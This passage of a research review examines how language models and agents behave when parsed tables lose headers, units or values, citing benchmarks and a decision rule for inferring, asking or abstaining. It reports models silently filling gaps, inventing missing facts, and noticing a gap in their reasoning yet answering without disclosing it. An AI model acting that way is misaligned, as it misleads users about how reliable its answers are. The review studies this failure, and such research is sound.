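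Having to complete a table may put similar pressure on a model. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are the Financial Reasoning from LLMs Credible?*, asked models to calculate financial indicators from company accounts, either one at a time or several in a table. One model had to find the annual growth of a company's net assets. The calculation needed the figure for the end of the period and the figure for the same date a year earlier, but the earlier figure was in another report. The model instead used the neighbouring "Beginning of Period" figure from the balance sheet and got −3.25 percent rather than the correct −4.22 percent.

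This error is close to silent imputation, because the cell looked complete but held a believable wrong number. Tong and colleagues blame the effort of producing a table, since the model chose the right period when they asked for the same indicator on its own. However, that question was about another company, so this single pair of examples can't show that the table caused the error.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lower overall score for tables is not evidence that models calculate each value less accurately when they have a table to fill. It got 79.6 percent of single values right and 70.7 percent of tables, but a table counted as right only if every value was right, and tables had 7.75 values on average. If each value had independently had a 79.6 percent chance of being right, only about 17 percent of the tables would have passed. This doesn't prove that tables help, because values in the same table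 tend to be right or wrong together, and the questions differed.

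## Do models notice when a table lacks what a question needs?

Models find many missing values when told to look for errors, but when answering a question they often fill the gap or work around it without saying so. Few experiments delete a header or a unit and then check what the model discloses, so most of the evidence comes from similar losses, such as blank cells, missing pictures and maths problems that lack a needed fact.

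### Damaged tables

*RADAR* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models answer questions about faulty tables. Data scientists wrote 53 tasks based on real tables. They also wrote programs that damage the tables by deleting values, inserting placeholders such as 9999, adding implausible outliers, mixing formats, or creating contradictions such as a taxi ride that ends before it begins. Varying the size of the tables produced 2,980 test cases.

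In one set of tests, the models could run Python code. These are the percentages of exactly right answers for five of them:

| Model | Clean tables | Missing values | Contradictions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| o4-mini | 100 | 50.9 | 41.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.1 | 37.7 | 30.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96.2 | 35.8 | 25.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.9 | 73.6 | 44.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.9 | 39.6 | 48.2 |

Missing values lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 11 points and GPT-4.1's by 60. The models had instructions to watch for all five faults, so an agent without such a warning might do worse. The paper highlights a 59 percent drop for o4-mini, but that figure matches only the model's result for contradictions. Across the five faults, o4-mini still averaged 62 percent correct.

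RADAR scores whether a model repairs a fault correctly, not whether it mentions the fault. Suppose the task is to compute the average taxi fare per mile, and one ride has no distance. The right answer leaves that ride out. Code that drops every row with a blank gets full marks, even if the model never tells the user about the dropped ride. A model that points out the blank but fills it with a poor estimate gets no marks.

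Gu, Zhang and colleagues saw models use such routines without identifying the actual problem. o4-mini with code answered correctly 68 percent of the time when the right repair was to discard rows, but only 45 percent of the time when it had to work out or replace a value.

Every RADAR question has a correct answer, so the benchmark can't show whether a model would decline to answer when a table can't be repaired. A lost unit can make repair impossible, because it affects the whole table and the agent can't avoid it by leaving out a few rows.

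*Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* uses RADAR's tables to test finding errors separately from handling them. GPT-5 Mini, Qwen Plus and MiniMax-M2.5 had to list the rows with errors that could affect the answer. Without code, GPT-5 Mini found all of these rows in 44 percent of cases when they were near the top of the table and in 61 percent when they were near the bottom. The other two models also did better near the bottom. Models may therefore also miss problems in headers, which are usually at the top, although the researchers moved only rows of data.

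The researchers then marked the errors for the models and told them to correct each one or exclude its row. This changed accuracy little compared with the unmarked tables. When the models could use code, they scored 39 to 59 points higher on tables that people had repaired than on the marked tables. Many wrong answers on RADAR may therefore come from poor repairs, and the drop in accuracy is a poor measure of how often models overlook a gap. Missing values made up only a fifth of the cases in the error-finding test, so the results may differ for missing values alone.

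### Missing pictures and column names

Trivedi, Titiya and colleagues (2025), in *MMTABREAL*, collected 500 tables that contain pictures such as flags, logos and charts. Each of their 4,021 questions depends on at least one picture. In one test they removed all the pictures, gave the models only the text, and counted how often the models answered "unknown":

| Model | "Unknown" | Right answers | Other answers |
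|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o Mini | 46% | 31% | 23% |
| Llama 3-8B | 42% | 27% | 31% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 38% | 19% | 43% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 36% | 18% | 45% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 12% | 34% | 53% |

The last two columns are estimates made by weighting the published scores for four types of question by how common each type is, on the assumption that the scores cover all the questions. "Other answers" are mostly wrong but include some right ones in the wrong form.

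Answering was not always a mistake, since the remaining text could sometimes identify a missing picture. But Mixtral's results show how guessing can raise a score. It got about 3 percentage points more answers right than GPT-4o Mini, but also gave more than twice as many answers that were neither right nor "unknown". Mixtral answered "unknown" least often, so it was surely the least conservative model, although Trivedi and colleagues say it handled uncertainty conservatively. All five models are now old, and current ones may behave differently.

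Lost column names are closer to lost headers. *Metadata Reconstruction from Values Alone* (2026) describes a system that infers what the columns of an undocumented database mean from their values. The model can decline to answer. One version of the system offered a meaning for 42 percent of the columns with Gemini and 82 percent with Claude Sonnet.

The researchers checked that their software was not missing refusals by Sonnet because of how they were worded. It recognised 123 of Sonnet's refusals, in the same phrases that Gemini used. The figures show that the choice of model can greatly change how many gaps a user hears about, though they don't measure how many of the proposed meanings were right.

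The system also relies on the model to indicate when it can't identify a column. The surrounding code accepts a name if the model gives it confidently. If the model declines to name the column, the code stores the refusal as the column's description, and a later program could treat it as real.

### Searching for errors on request

He, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, tested whether models can find errors in 973 financial documents, most of them Chinese. The documents contained 4,123 inserted errors of 15 types. The models received definitions and examples of every type and had to list all the errors they could find. Four of the types resemble parsing losses:

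| Inserted error | Example | Found by GPT-4o | Found by Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Missing number | An area given as "square meters", with no figure | 74% | 41% |
| Other missing value | A project name left blank | 68% | 48% |
| Wrong unit | A duration of 180 hours instead of 180 days | 90% | 62% |
| Omitted detail | A price without its weekly change | 49% | 19% |

Both models were worst at finding omitted details, whose removal still leaves a complete sentence. A table that has lost its unit line is probably more like these sentences than like one with a visible gap. Only 19 percent of the details GPT-4o reported as omitted were actually missing.

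The figures may overstate GPT-4o's ability, because the researchers used it to create and screen the errors. Human reviewers then removed any error that a reader could not infer from the context. They would have removed a wrong unit that looked plausible, so GPT-4o's 90 percent is little evidence of how well it handles wrong units that the context doesn't reveal.

A model got credit only if it quoted the right sentence and chose the right type of error. In one case, GPT-4o flagged a wrong unit but called it a formatting error, which counted as a miss.

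People miss such errors too. Two finance students found 61 percent of the errors in the category that includes missing values, and GPT-4o found 79 percent. However, the students reviewed only a sample of 100 documents. On a smaller English test, the newer GPT-5 found half of all the errors.

### Questions without enough information

A model that can find a gap when asked may still not mention it while answering a question. Kirichenko and colleagues' AbstentionBench tests this with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. According to *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026), the questions in thirteen parts of the benchmark lack a premise they need. The rest cover problems such as false premises and facts that have changed.

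Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24 percent less often on average, and abstention fell even in maths and science, where reasoning training usually helps. When the researchers let s1.1 reason for longer, its accuracy rose but its abstention rate stayed flat or fell. Varying the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results, so the pattern may not hold for every reasoning model.

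Kirichenko and colleagues deleted everything before the final question in some of the maths and science questions. A parser that loses a header does much subtler damage. In *Load-Bearing Context*, Majmudar and Filatova (2026) came closer to that kind of damage by deleting one example from each of 53 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad.

Each puzzle gives sentences in an unfamiliar language with English translations, then asks the solver to translate new ones. The examples are supposed to contain everything the solver needs. In one Pali puzzle, only the third example contains *hoti*, meaning "is". Deleting that example removes the evidence needed for two questions but leaves a puzzle that looks complete.

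Majmudar and Filatova made two damaged versions of each puzzle, one missing a random example and the other missing the example whose loss would affect the most questions. They counted a question as affected if it or its answer used a word that appeared only in the deleted example. By this measure, 46 of the 53 puzzles had at least one example that the solver needed.

The models were instructed to use only the information provided and to write "N/A" if they couldn't answer. GPT-5.4 abstained on 2 of the 106 damaged puzzles, Gemini 3 Flash on 6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 30. These counts fall to 0, 2 and 21 after excluding abstentions unrelated to the damage, where the model had also abstained on the original puzzle. Claude abstained about as often after random deletions as after targeted ones, so even its abstentions were not closely tied to the damage.

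The models recognised much of the damage when they were given the original puzzle and its answers along with the targeted version. Gemini judged 33 of the 46 puzzles unsolvable, Claude 28 and GPT-5.4 23. This task is easier because the model can compare the two versions, whereas an agent that receives only parsed text has no original.

Answering instead of abstaining was not always an error. A solver could sometimes recover a deleted word from related forms elsewhere in the puzzle, and the models' training data might have included the language or the published answers. Gemini's accuracy on a Cherokee puzzle rose from 70 to 90 percent after the removal of an example it had labeled critical. But the instructions prohibited outside knowledge, so a correct answer from memory, presented as if it followed from the examples, has the same flaw as a lucky guess at a lost unit.

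### Gaps that models detect but do not report

In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for signs that models recognise a gap before they answer. They gave five open reasoning models maths problems that were unanswerable, often because a key fact was missing, and prompted them to answer "I don't know" in such cases. The models did so for only 17 to 54 percent of the problems in one dataset. Sometimes they invented the missing fact or kept reasoning until they ran out of space.

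The researchers then interrupted the models' reasoning and asked for an immediate answer. The models correctly answered "I don't know" at some point on more than half of the problems that had led to endless reasoning. They could often explain what was wrong with the problem too.

Liu, Liu and colleagues also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell answerable from unanswerable problems using a model's internal activity. By the end of the reasoning, most of the probes were right more than 80 percent of the time. This shows that the activity contains information about whether a problem can be answered, but not that the model uses that information to write its answer. The word "Knowingly" in the paper's title therefore slightly overstates the finding.

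*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) reports a related signal, which measures how strongly a model leans towards starting an answer rather than a refusal. The researchers studied it in ordinary question answering, including questions whose supporting document they had removed. The signal still favours an answer for some unanswerable questions.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, measured how often models mention a gap in their reasoning and then answer anyway. They used maths problems with missing premises and parts of AbstentionBench, including medical questions. The table divides the responses of two models into three groups, calculated from the published rates:

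| Model and method | Gap not mentioned | Mentioned, then answered | Abstained |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, unchanged | 54.7% | 26.7% | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, told to check first | 43.5% | 3.8% | 52.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, retrained | 11.3% | 0.2% | 88.5% |
| Qwen3-Thinking, unchanged | 47.1% | 31.8% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking, told to check first | 27.2% | 7.0% | 65.8% |
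| Qwen3-Thinking, retrained | 27.1% | 0.5% | 72.4% |

The unchanged models' reasoning mentioned the gap before about a third of the failures in one case and 40 percent in the other. An instruction to check for missing information and state what was missing prevented most of these failures, but it was less effective against those in which the reasoning never mentioned the gap.

Gu, Li and colleagues retrained the models to judge whether a question is answerable before trying to solve it. The retrained models abstained even more often, but they also declined 5 to 8 percent of the answerable questions. Their accuracy on answerable questions fell by 4 to 5 points.

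### Agents that guess instead of asking

Agents can often ask the user for missing information, but recent tests show that they seldom do. *EgoUseBench* (2026) gave agents requests that could refer to more than one item on a website. In 78 runs, the agent finished with the right item, which counts as success by the usual measure. The researchers reviewed all 78 and found that in 69 the agent had chosen while at least two items still fitted the request. A clarifying answer had established which item was meant in only three.

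*PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested computer-use agents with users who left some of their requirements unsaid. On tasks that involved finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23 percent of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 12 percent. No other model exceeded 5 percent. When agents did ask, they usually hadn't identified what was missing. Of the 609 questions all the models asked, only 24 percent concerned something the user had left out, while 53 percent concerned something the user had already said.

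In *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of agents on mobile phones, the best agent asked for just 44 percent of the details that only the user could supply. *AM-Bench* (2026) found that agents succeeded 12.5 percentage points less often when part of the goal was missing than when it was ambiguous, possibly because an ambiguous phrase gives the agent something to question.

An agent with a damaged table can also reopen the original file. Agents that are reluctant to interrupt a person may be more willing to do that, but they would still have to notice that something was missing.

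### Why models stay silent

These results could mean that models don't detect the missing information, that they detect it but don't disclose it, or that their training rewarded guessing. These explanations overlap, because rewarding guesses could make a model less likely both to look for missing information and to report it.

Failing to notice missing information is probably the largest part of the problem for the two models in the table above, and it may be an even larger part when something plausible fills the gap. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) gives the example of a sales problem with no price. When the only added detail was that the seller was born in Ohio, a model replied that it couldn't determine the total. When the added detail was instead a supposed price of $3, the model used it without comment.

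Using the price was reasonable because the user had supplied it as an assumption. In other cases, though, models falsely wrote that the source passage stated the invented fact. An agent might make the same mistake with a header invented by a parser, and it would have even less reason to doubt the header.

There is also good evidence that models detect gaps without disclosing them. A short instruction made this much less common in both of Gu, Li and colleagues' models, which suggests that the models could report the gap but did not treat reporting it as part of the task. The tests with financial documents, which support this indirectly, found that Qwen3-14B identified 41 percent of the missing numbers when it reasoned first and 20 percent when it did not. Reasoning helped this model find gaps on request, while training for reasoning made other models less likely to abstain. The models and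 tasks differed, but the contrast suggests that such training may harm disclosure more than detection.

Training can encourage guessing in the same way as the extraction scores in the previous section. If only right answers earn points, a model can earn points by guessing but not by abstaining.

In one experiment, Gu, Li and colleagues used a reward that gave 1 point for a right answer or for abstaining on an unanswerable question, and took away 1 point for abstaining on an answerable one. Suppose the model gets 90 percent of answerable questions right, and let *q* be the probability that a question is unanswerable. Abstaining then earns 2*q* − 1 points on average and answering earns 0.9(1 − *q*), so abstaining earns more only when *q* is above about 66 percent.

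Training with this reward raised abstention from 19 to 53 percent in one model and from 21 to 64 percent in the other. In the DeepSeek model, it also raised the share of gaps mentioned in the reasoning from 45 to 65 percent. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that even a reward for efficiency can improve abstention. But Kirichenko and colleagues followed one family of models through its stages of training and found that abstention fell after the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers.

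Like training, a form that requires an answer can push models to guess. *PhantomFill* (2026) found that models invent answers to complete such forms, much as they do with the blank fields discussed in the previous section.

An experiment could help show whether models fail to detect a missing unit or detect it without reporting it. Researchers would delete the unit from a set of tables and ask a model for an amount in euros. In a fresh conversation, they would then ask whether each table states its unit. If the model wrongly answers that it does, it has failed to detect the loss. If it reports the loss only when asked, it can detect it, although the question may have prompted it to look.

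The researchers could also run the first question again with a visible note where the unit should be. If the model still gives a definite amount without a caveat, the reason can't be that it failed to notice the gap. They could test the role of training by comparing versions of the same model trained with and without a reward for abstaining.

The scoring would have to distinguish stated assumptions from silent ones. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) does this for 274 problems with missing premises, sorting responses into silent invention, explicit assumptions, conditional answers, requests for information and abstention. *AgentHabit* (2026) separates flagged from unflagged assumptions when agents carry out everyday tasks. Researchers could use either scheme to calculate a silent imputation rate, the share of cases with missing context in which a system answers without flagging the gap.

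Until someone runs such an experiment, the existing results are only a rough guide to lost headers and units. Missing units may be harder for a model to notice than missing facts in maths problems. A missing price stops a model from calculating a total, but in the invented revenue table it can subtract 6,020 from 6,085 without knowing the unit. It needs the unit only when it writes the answer, and it may then add "thousands of euros" simply because that is a normal way to finish the sentence.

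By contrast, when the header row is blank, the model has to deal with the gap to answer a question about a particular year. Current models may also detect more gaps than the older models used in many of these tests, but the 2026 results for agents and puzzles give little reason to expect current models to report those gaps without being told to.

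## How does lost structure affect agents' answers and calculations?

Parsing can remove whole sentences as well as headers and units. Researchers have measured the harm from missing text more directly than the harm from missing labels.

### How small damage removes answers

*OCR Hinders RAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) showed early on that parsing errors carry through to answers. Its benchmark, OHRBench, has 8,498 questions about 8,561 page images from seven fields, including law and finance. Even with the best parser tested, question-answering systems performed at least 14 percent worse than with correct text. Errors that changed the meaning of the text consistently and significantly reduced performance. The effect of formatting differences, such as a table in LaTeX instead of Markdown, depended on the search method and the model.

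Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Document Parsers Break?*, tested whether the size of damage to a page matters as much as its position. They added creases, stamps, thin lines and erased patches to 1,000 pages, in 29 setups, and compared the output of two parsers, MinerU and PP-StructureV3, before and after the damage. A large erased patch can leave most of a paragraph's structure intact, while a thin line across a row of text can make a parser skip that row. The parser then joins the text on either side, leaving no visible gap in the output.

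Their audit method, ProSA, measures the share of blocks (paragraphs, titles, tables and so on) that don't survive the damage. For each block in the clean output, it finds the block in the damaged output whose box overlaps it most. The original block survives if it meets two conditions:

- The area that the two boxes share is at least 10 percent of the area they cover together.
- The text similarity is at least 0.5. This is the number of characters that the two texts have in common, in the same order, divided by the length of the longer text.

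If 3 of a page's 20 blocks fail, the structural loss rate is 0.15.

Across the 29 setups, the size of the damaged area explained 38 percent of the variation in character errors for MinerU and 11 percent for PP-StructureV3. The structural loss rate explained 73 percent for MinerU and 92 percent for PP-StructureV3. The loss rate explained more partly because it compares the same pairs of blocks as the character error rate, and both rise when the text changes. For PP-StructureV3, losses of text alone explained 90 percent of the variation, while losses of position explained only 19 percent.

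The loss rate can also miss a lost unit or header. If the parser drops the unit from the 53-character caption "Consolidated revenue by region, in thousands of euros", the remaining 30 characters give a similarity of 0.57, and the caption counts as intact. A long table that loses only its header row would usually count as intact too, because most of its text remains.

The effect on answers is better evidence that small structural damage matters. Chen and colleagues had a language model write questions about the clean text. They kept 975 whose short answers appeared word for word in both parsers' clean output. A model then answered the same questions from the text of undamaged pages and of pages with three kinds of damage:

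| Damage | Area affected | MinerU: exact answers | MinerU: answer missing | PP-StructureV3: exact answers | PP-StructureV3: answer missing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0% | 63.5% | 0.0% | 63.6% | 0.0% |
| Small erased patch | 0.10% | 63.1% | 1.1% | 63.1% | 2.3% |
| Small structural damage | 0.11% | 56.2% | 13.7% | 58.1% | 12.2% |
| Large erased area | 16.61% | 38.8% | 36.8% | 38.4% | 39.6% |

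The small erased patch barely changed the results. Damage of almost the same size to the page's structure lowered MinerU's score by 7.3 points and PP-StructureV3's by 5.5 points. Two other models that answered the same questions showed similar differences.

"Answer missing" means that the correct answer no longer appears in the parsed text, not that the model declined to answer. Chen and colleagues instructed the model to reply "NOT_FOUND" if the text lacked the answer, but they don't report how often it did. Their test therefore doesn't show whether the model gave that reply or invented an answer when the evidence was missing.

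The missing answers are enough to explain the drop. With MinerU, the model got 63.5 percent of questions right on clean pages. If it had done equally well on the 13.7 percent of questions whose answers later disappeared, then getting all of those wrong would have lowered its score by 8.7 points, slightly more than the actual 7.3. The actual drop may be smaller because the model answered a few of these questions by repairing damaged text, or because they were harder to begin with.

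Damage also makes the right passage harder to find. A keyword search of MinerU's clean text placed the answer among its top five passages for 94.6 percent of questions, compared with 93.8 percent after the small erasure and 81.0 percent after the structural damage.

Much of the harm came from a few pages. When Chen and colleagues restored the 10 percent of pages with the highest structural loss rates, they recovered 35 percent of the lost accuracy with MinerU and 65 percent with PP-StructureV3. Restoring the pages with the largest damaged areas recovered only about 4 percent with either parser, less than restoring pages at random would. But calculating the loss rate requires a clean copy of each page, which an agent with a single bad scan doesn't have.

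The results are less clear for parsers built on vision-language models. Chen and colleagues tested one, PaddleOCR-VL-1.6, with 221 questions about 80 pages. Structural damage removed more blocks than an erasure of similar size, but the difference in missing answers was only 2.3 percentage points and could be due to chance.

### When labels and values come apart

A parser can keep every character and still make a value hard to interpret. Barzelay, Azulai and colleagues (2026), in *VAREX*, tested this with 1,777 US government forms that they had filled in with invented data. They gave models each form as plain text, as text with spaces that kept the columns aligned, as an image, and as aligned text with the image. These are the percentages of fields that five of the models got exactly right:

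| Model | Plain text | Aligned text | Image | Aligned text and image |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93.3 | 96.5 | 97.3 | 97.8 |
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 95.8 | 94.8 | 96.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 91.8 | 95.9 | – | – |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 88.0 | 94.4 | 96.6 | 97.1 |
| InternVL3.5 2B | 75.8 | 88.9 | 85.6 | 89.4 |

Aligning the text removed about half of Gemini's errors and more than half of InternVL's. The gain ranged from 3 to 18 percentage points across all the models. Newer models would probably lose less from plain text, because even the best model in this table, Gemini 2.5 Flash, dates from 2025.

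One of the forms is an application from a retired judge. Its plain-text version lists the printed labels first and the applicant's entries at the end. Two phone numbers appear one after the other, far from the labels "Daytime" and "Other". The parser has kept both the numbers and the labels, but a model has to work out which number belongs to which label.

Barzelay and colleagues told the models to return null for any field they couldn't find. They don't report how many errors were nulls and how many were wrong values, so their results don't show how often the models silently filled in missing values. They also say their scoring doesn't penalise a value that a model puts in the wrong field of the right table row, so the benefit of alignment may be larger than they measured.

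An image preserves the layout, but the model must still be able to read it. When Barzelay and colleagues reduced the resolution from 200 to 50 dots per inch, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 98.0 to 96.3 percent and Qwen3-VL 8B's from 96.6 to 56.9 percent. Some of the errors were believable, such as when Ministral 14B misread the surname "Jaimes" as "James" and an issue date of 28 February as 8 February on an application about lost savings bonds.

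### Wrong units and periods in finance

Models also misuse labels that are present in their input. *Fin-RATE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 7,500 questions about company filings and gave them the passages they needed. A third of the questions asked how a company had changed over several years. GPT-5 with web search got 43.5 percent of these right, and human experts got 85.9 percent. The experts' score suggests that the passages usually contained enough information.

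On these questions, 5 percent of the errors were time mismatches, such as using the wrong financial year, and 35 percent came from misunderstanding what the question asked for. Jiang and colleagues also have a category for unit and scale errors, including wrong currencies, but they show its share only in charts. The shares are approximate because three language models classified the errors, and a label counted if any of them assigned it.

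Confusion about periods can also appear in other categories. In one example, a model found the right revenue figures, 70 percent for 2022 and 65 percent for 2023, but swapped the years, turning a fall of 5 percentage points into a rise. The same reversal happens in the invented revenue table when an agent guesses the wrong order of years, but this model had the years in its input.

Years also help software find the right passage. On the questions about change over time, keyword search found evidence from the right year 94 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for search by similarity of meaning. Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference to distinctive words such as years and financial terms. If a parser dropped the years from a table's headers, keyword search would probably lose much of this advantage, and the agent might receive a passage from the wrong year.

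Sometimes the agent gets a label without its definition. In *FinRetrieval*, Kim and Huang (2026) asked agents for 500 individual figures from a financial database. In the eight setups where agents could query the database, they made 501 errors, and 213 of these (43 percent) involved the wrong period. The most accurate agent, Claude Opus 4.5 with reasoning, made 46 errors, and 29 of these (63 percent) involved the wrong period.

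Most of these errors came from how the database labels financial years, not from parsing. It names each one after the calendar year in which it starts, so April 2022 to March 2023 is "2022FY", but its documentation didn't explain this clearly. Agents requested "2023FY" for that period and received the next year's figure, much as they might misread a column header that had lost its footnote. Accuracy was 64.7 percent for companies with a March year-end, compared with 95.8 percent for companies outside the US with a December year-end, where the convention makes no difference. The March figure rests on only 17 questions.

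Kim and Huang work for Daloopa, which runs the database. The share of period errors partly reflects the conventions of this one product, and better documentation might prevent many of these errors.

A wrong year or unit in an answer can therefore have several causes, and a better parser would remove only some of them:

| What happened to the context | Example | Would a better parser help? |
|---|---|---|
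| The parser lost it | "In thousands of euros" disappears | Yes |
| The parser separated it from the values | Phone numbers appear far from their labels | Yes |
| The model misused it | The model swaps 2022 and 2023 | No |
| The source never explained it | The database doesn't define "2022FY" | No |

### How a guess becomes a fact

An agent may use a guessed label before it writes an answer. To load the example revenue table into a program, it has to name the columns. It might call them "revenue_2024" and "revenue_2025", although the first column is for 2025. Code that subtracts "revenue_2024" from "revenue_2025" will then run without an error and show that revenue fell by 65,000 euros. If the agent saves the table with those column names, nothing in it will show another agent, or the same agent at a later step, that the years were guessed.

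A wrong unit can stay harmless for several steps. Suppose the agent assumes the same table is in millions of euros when it is in thousands. It first calculates growth and, with the years in the right order, correctly gets 1.08 percent. The unit cancels, so checking this answer would not reveal the error. It then compares the company's revenue with a loan of 3 million euros that it finds on another page. The loan equals 49 percent of revenue, but the agent calculates 0.05 percent.

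Later steps can also hide a gap that the parser marked correctly. Suppose three companies earn 2, 3 and 4 euros per share, and the parser returns null for a fourth because it can't read the figure. If a program then replaces null with zero, the average falls from 3 euros to 2.25. A search for profitable companies will also leave out the fourth, even if it earned more than the others.

Agents can also put a guess into a request to a tool. In Kim and Huang's tests, the database returned a real figure even when the agent had requested the wrong period. One question was about the low end of the revenue forecast that the software company Domo gave in March 2021 for the following quarter. The correct answer was $56.5 million. Agents looked under the forecast quarter and found $60 million, which came from a later announcement. Checking that the $60 million figure was in the database would not have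 revealed the error.

Kim and Huang describe cases in which an agent retrieved the right figure for a company's financial half-year, then made it wrong by adjusting it to fit the calendar.

Neat output from a tool may also make an agent less cautious. When Claude had only a web search that returned short extracts, it gave up on 55 percent of the questions. It sometimes found the right figure but declined to give it because it couldn't verify the source. With access to the database, Claude's most common error was to report a figure from the wrong period. The web search also gave Claude much less information, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of neat output.

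The risk of error grows when a task depends on several guesses. Suppose an agent builds a five-year revenue series from five annual reports, each of which has lost its unit, and it guesses each unit correctly 90 percent of the time. If the guesses are independent, all five will be right only 59 percent of the time (0.9 to the fifth power). However, a company usually formats its reports the same way every year, so the agent may well make the same guess five times. The series is then more likely to be entirely right, but if the guess is wrong, no sudden jump between years will reveal it.

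There seems to be no well-documented public case in which a parser lost a header or unit, an agent guessed it, and the guess led to a harmful decision. This is only weak evidence that such cases are rare, because they would be hard to identify. An investigator would need the original page, the parsed text and a record of the agent's steps. Kim and Huang could trace their agents' errors because they had recorded every tool call.

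## When should a model infer, ask or abstain?

The right response to a missing header or unit depends on how likely the agent's guess is to be right and how much harm a mistake would do. Going back to the page could prevent many errors, but it takes time, the page may be unavailable, and some guesses are safe enough that they don't need checking.

### The basic rule

The usual rule for abstaining comes from pattern recognition, where a machine that can't identify a character may reject it instead of guessing. C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) derives the best rule for rejection and the trade-off between errors and rejections.

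Let *L* be the cost of a wrong answer, *c* the cost of checking or abstaining, and *p* the probability that the guess is right. A right guess costs nothing, so guessing costs (1 − *p*)*L* on average. That is less than *c* when

*p* > 1 − *c*/*L*

In the revenue example, the agent gives "thousands of euros" a probability of 0.80. Suppose that checking the page means a loss of 5, in whatever unit the user chooses. If a wrong answer means a loss of 1,000, the threshold is 0.995. Guessing has an expected loss of 200, 40 times that of checking, so the agent should open the page. If a wrong answer means a loss of only 10, the threshold is 0.5 and guessing has an expected loss of 2, so the agent may infer the unit. The two options have the same expected loss when *L*, the loss from a wrong answer, is 25.

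As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, the agent only has to know which side of the threshold *p* is on. With a threshold of 0.5, probabilities of 0.7 and 0.9 lead to the same choice.

The cost *c* depends on what the agent does instead of guessing. Opening the file may take a few seconds of computing, asking interrupts the user, and abstaining leaves the user without an answer. *Learning with Rejection* gives the examples of ordering more medical tests and passing a caller to a human representative. An agent should normally open the file and check the page first, because *c* is usually lowest there and the page often has the answer.

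### Adding disclosure

The agent can also infer the unit and tell the user it has done so. Disclosure adds a small loss *d*, mainly the user's time, but reduces the harm of a wrong guess to a fraction *h* of what it would have been. The average loss is then *d* + (1 − *p*)*hL*.

Suppose that reading the note costs 1, and that readers catch enough wrong guesses to cut the harm to a tenth. With *p* still at 0.80, the average costs are:

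| Cost of a wrong answer | Infer silently | Infer and say so | Check the page |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 1 | 1.1 | 5 |
| 10 | 2 | 1.2 | 5 |
| 100 | 20 | 3 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 21 | 5 |

If a wrong answer carries a loss between about 6 and 200, the agent minimizes expected loss by stating its assumption. This includes a loss of 10, where the basic rule allowed a silent guess. At 1,000, the agent should still check, although it now needs a 0.96 probability of being right to skip the check, down from 0.995.

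Disclosure helps only if somebody reads the note, so *h* is 1 when the answer goes to a program that ignores notes. A user who sees dozens of caveats a day may stop reading them, which also raises *h*. The agent should therefore mention only assumptions that could change the answer. A guess about the unit affects revenue in euros but not percentage growth.

Disclosure is especially useful when the agent doesn't know how much harm a mistake would do. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture by the OpenAI researcher Adam Kalai, gives the example of a wrong birthday, which may do no harm in conversation but could do serious harm in a hospital that uses birthdays to verify a patient's treatment. The user usually knows which situation applies, and a note lets them decide whether to check.

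### When the probability is unreliable

Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exact, and *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) argues that nobody has exact probabilities in practice. In *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000), Fumera, Roli and Giacinto showed that errors in the estimates make a single threshold suboptimal, and proposed a separate one for each class. An agent that guesses "thousands" too often could likewise require more confidence for that guess than for "millions".

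Language models can be badly overconfident. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave ten models questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test. The average gap between the models' stated confidence and their accuracy ranged from 47 to 85 percentage points. Inferring a unit is usually easier than answering these questions, so the gap is probably smaller, but even a modest gap can lead an agent to guess when it should check. Suppose the penalty is 20 for a wrong answer and 5 for checking. An agent that is 80 percent confident expects an average penalty of 4 from guessing, so it guesses. If such guesses are right only 60 percent of the time, the average penalty is 8.

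The list of candidates may also be incomplete. Indian companies often report in lakhs (hundreds of thousands) or crores (tens of millions), and an agent that considers only thousands and millions will split all its confidence between two wrong answers. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) distinguishes ambiguous cases, where several known answers fit, from novel cases, which are unlike the training data. Many models' confidence scores detect only the ambiguous cases.

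The decision changes when many guesses share one cause. Suppose 100 tables from the same template have all lost their unit. Each guess has a 20 percent chance of being wrong, a wrong answer carries a penalty of 10, and a check carries a penalty of 5. If the agent considers each table separately, the average penalty for guessing is 2, so it infers all 100 units. But if the tables all use the same unit, the guesses are either all right or all wrong. The agent then has a 20 percent chance of a 1,000 penalty, an average of 200, when a single check with a penalty of 5 would settle every table. The confidence threshold for inferring the whole batch is 1 − 5/(100 × 10), or 0.995, the same as for one table where an error carries a penalty of 1,000.

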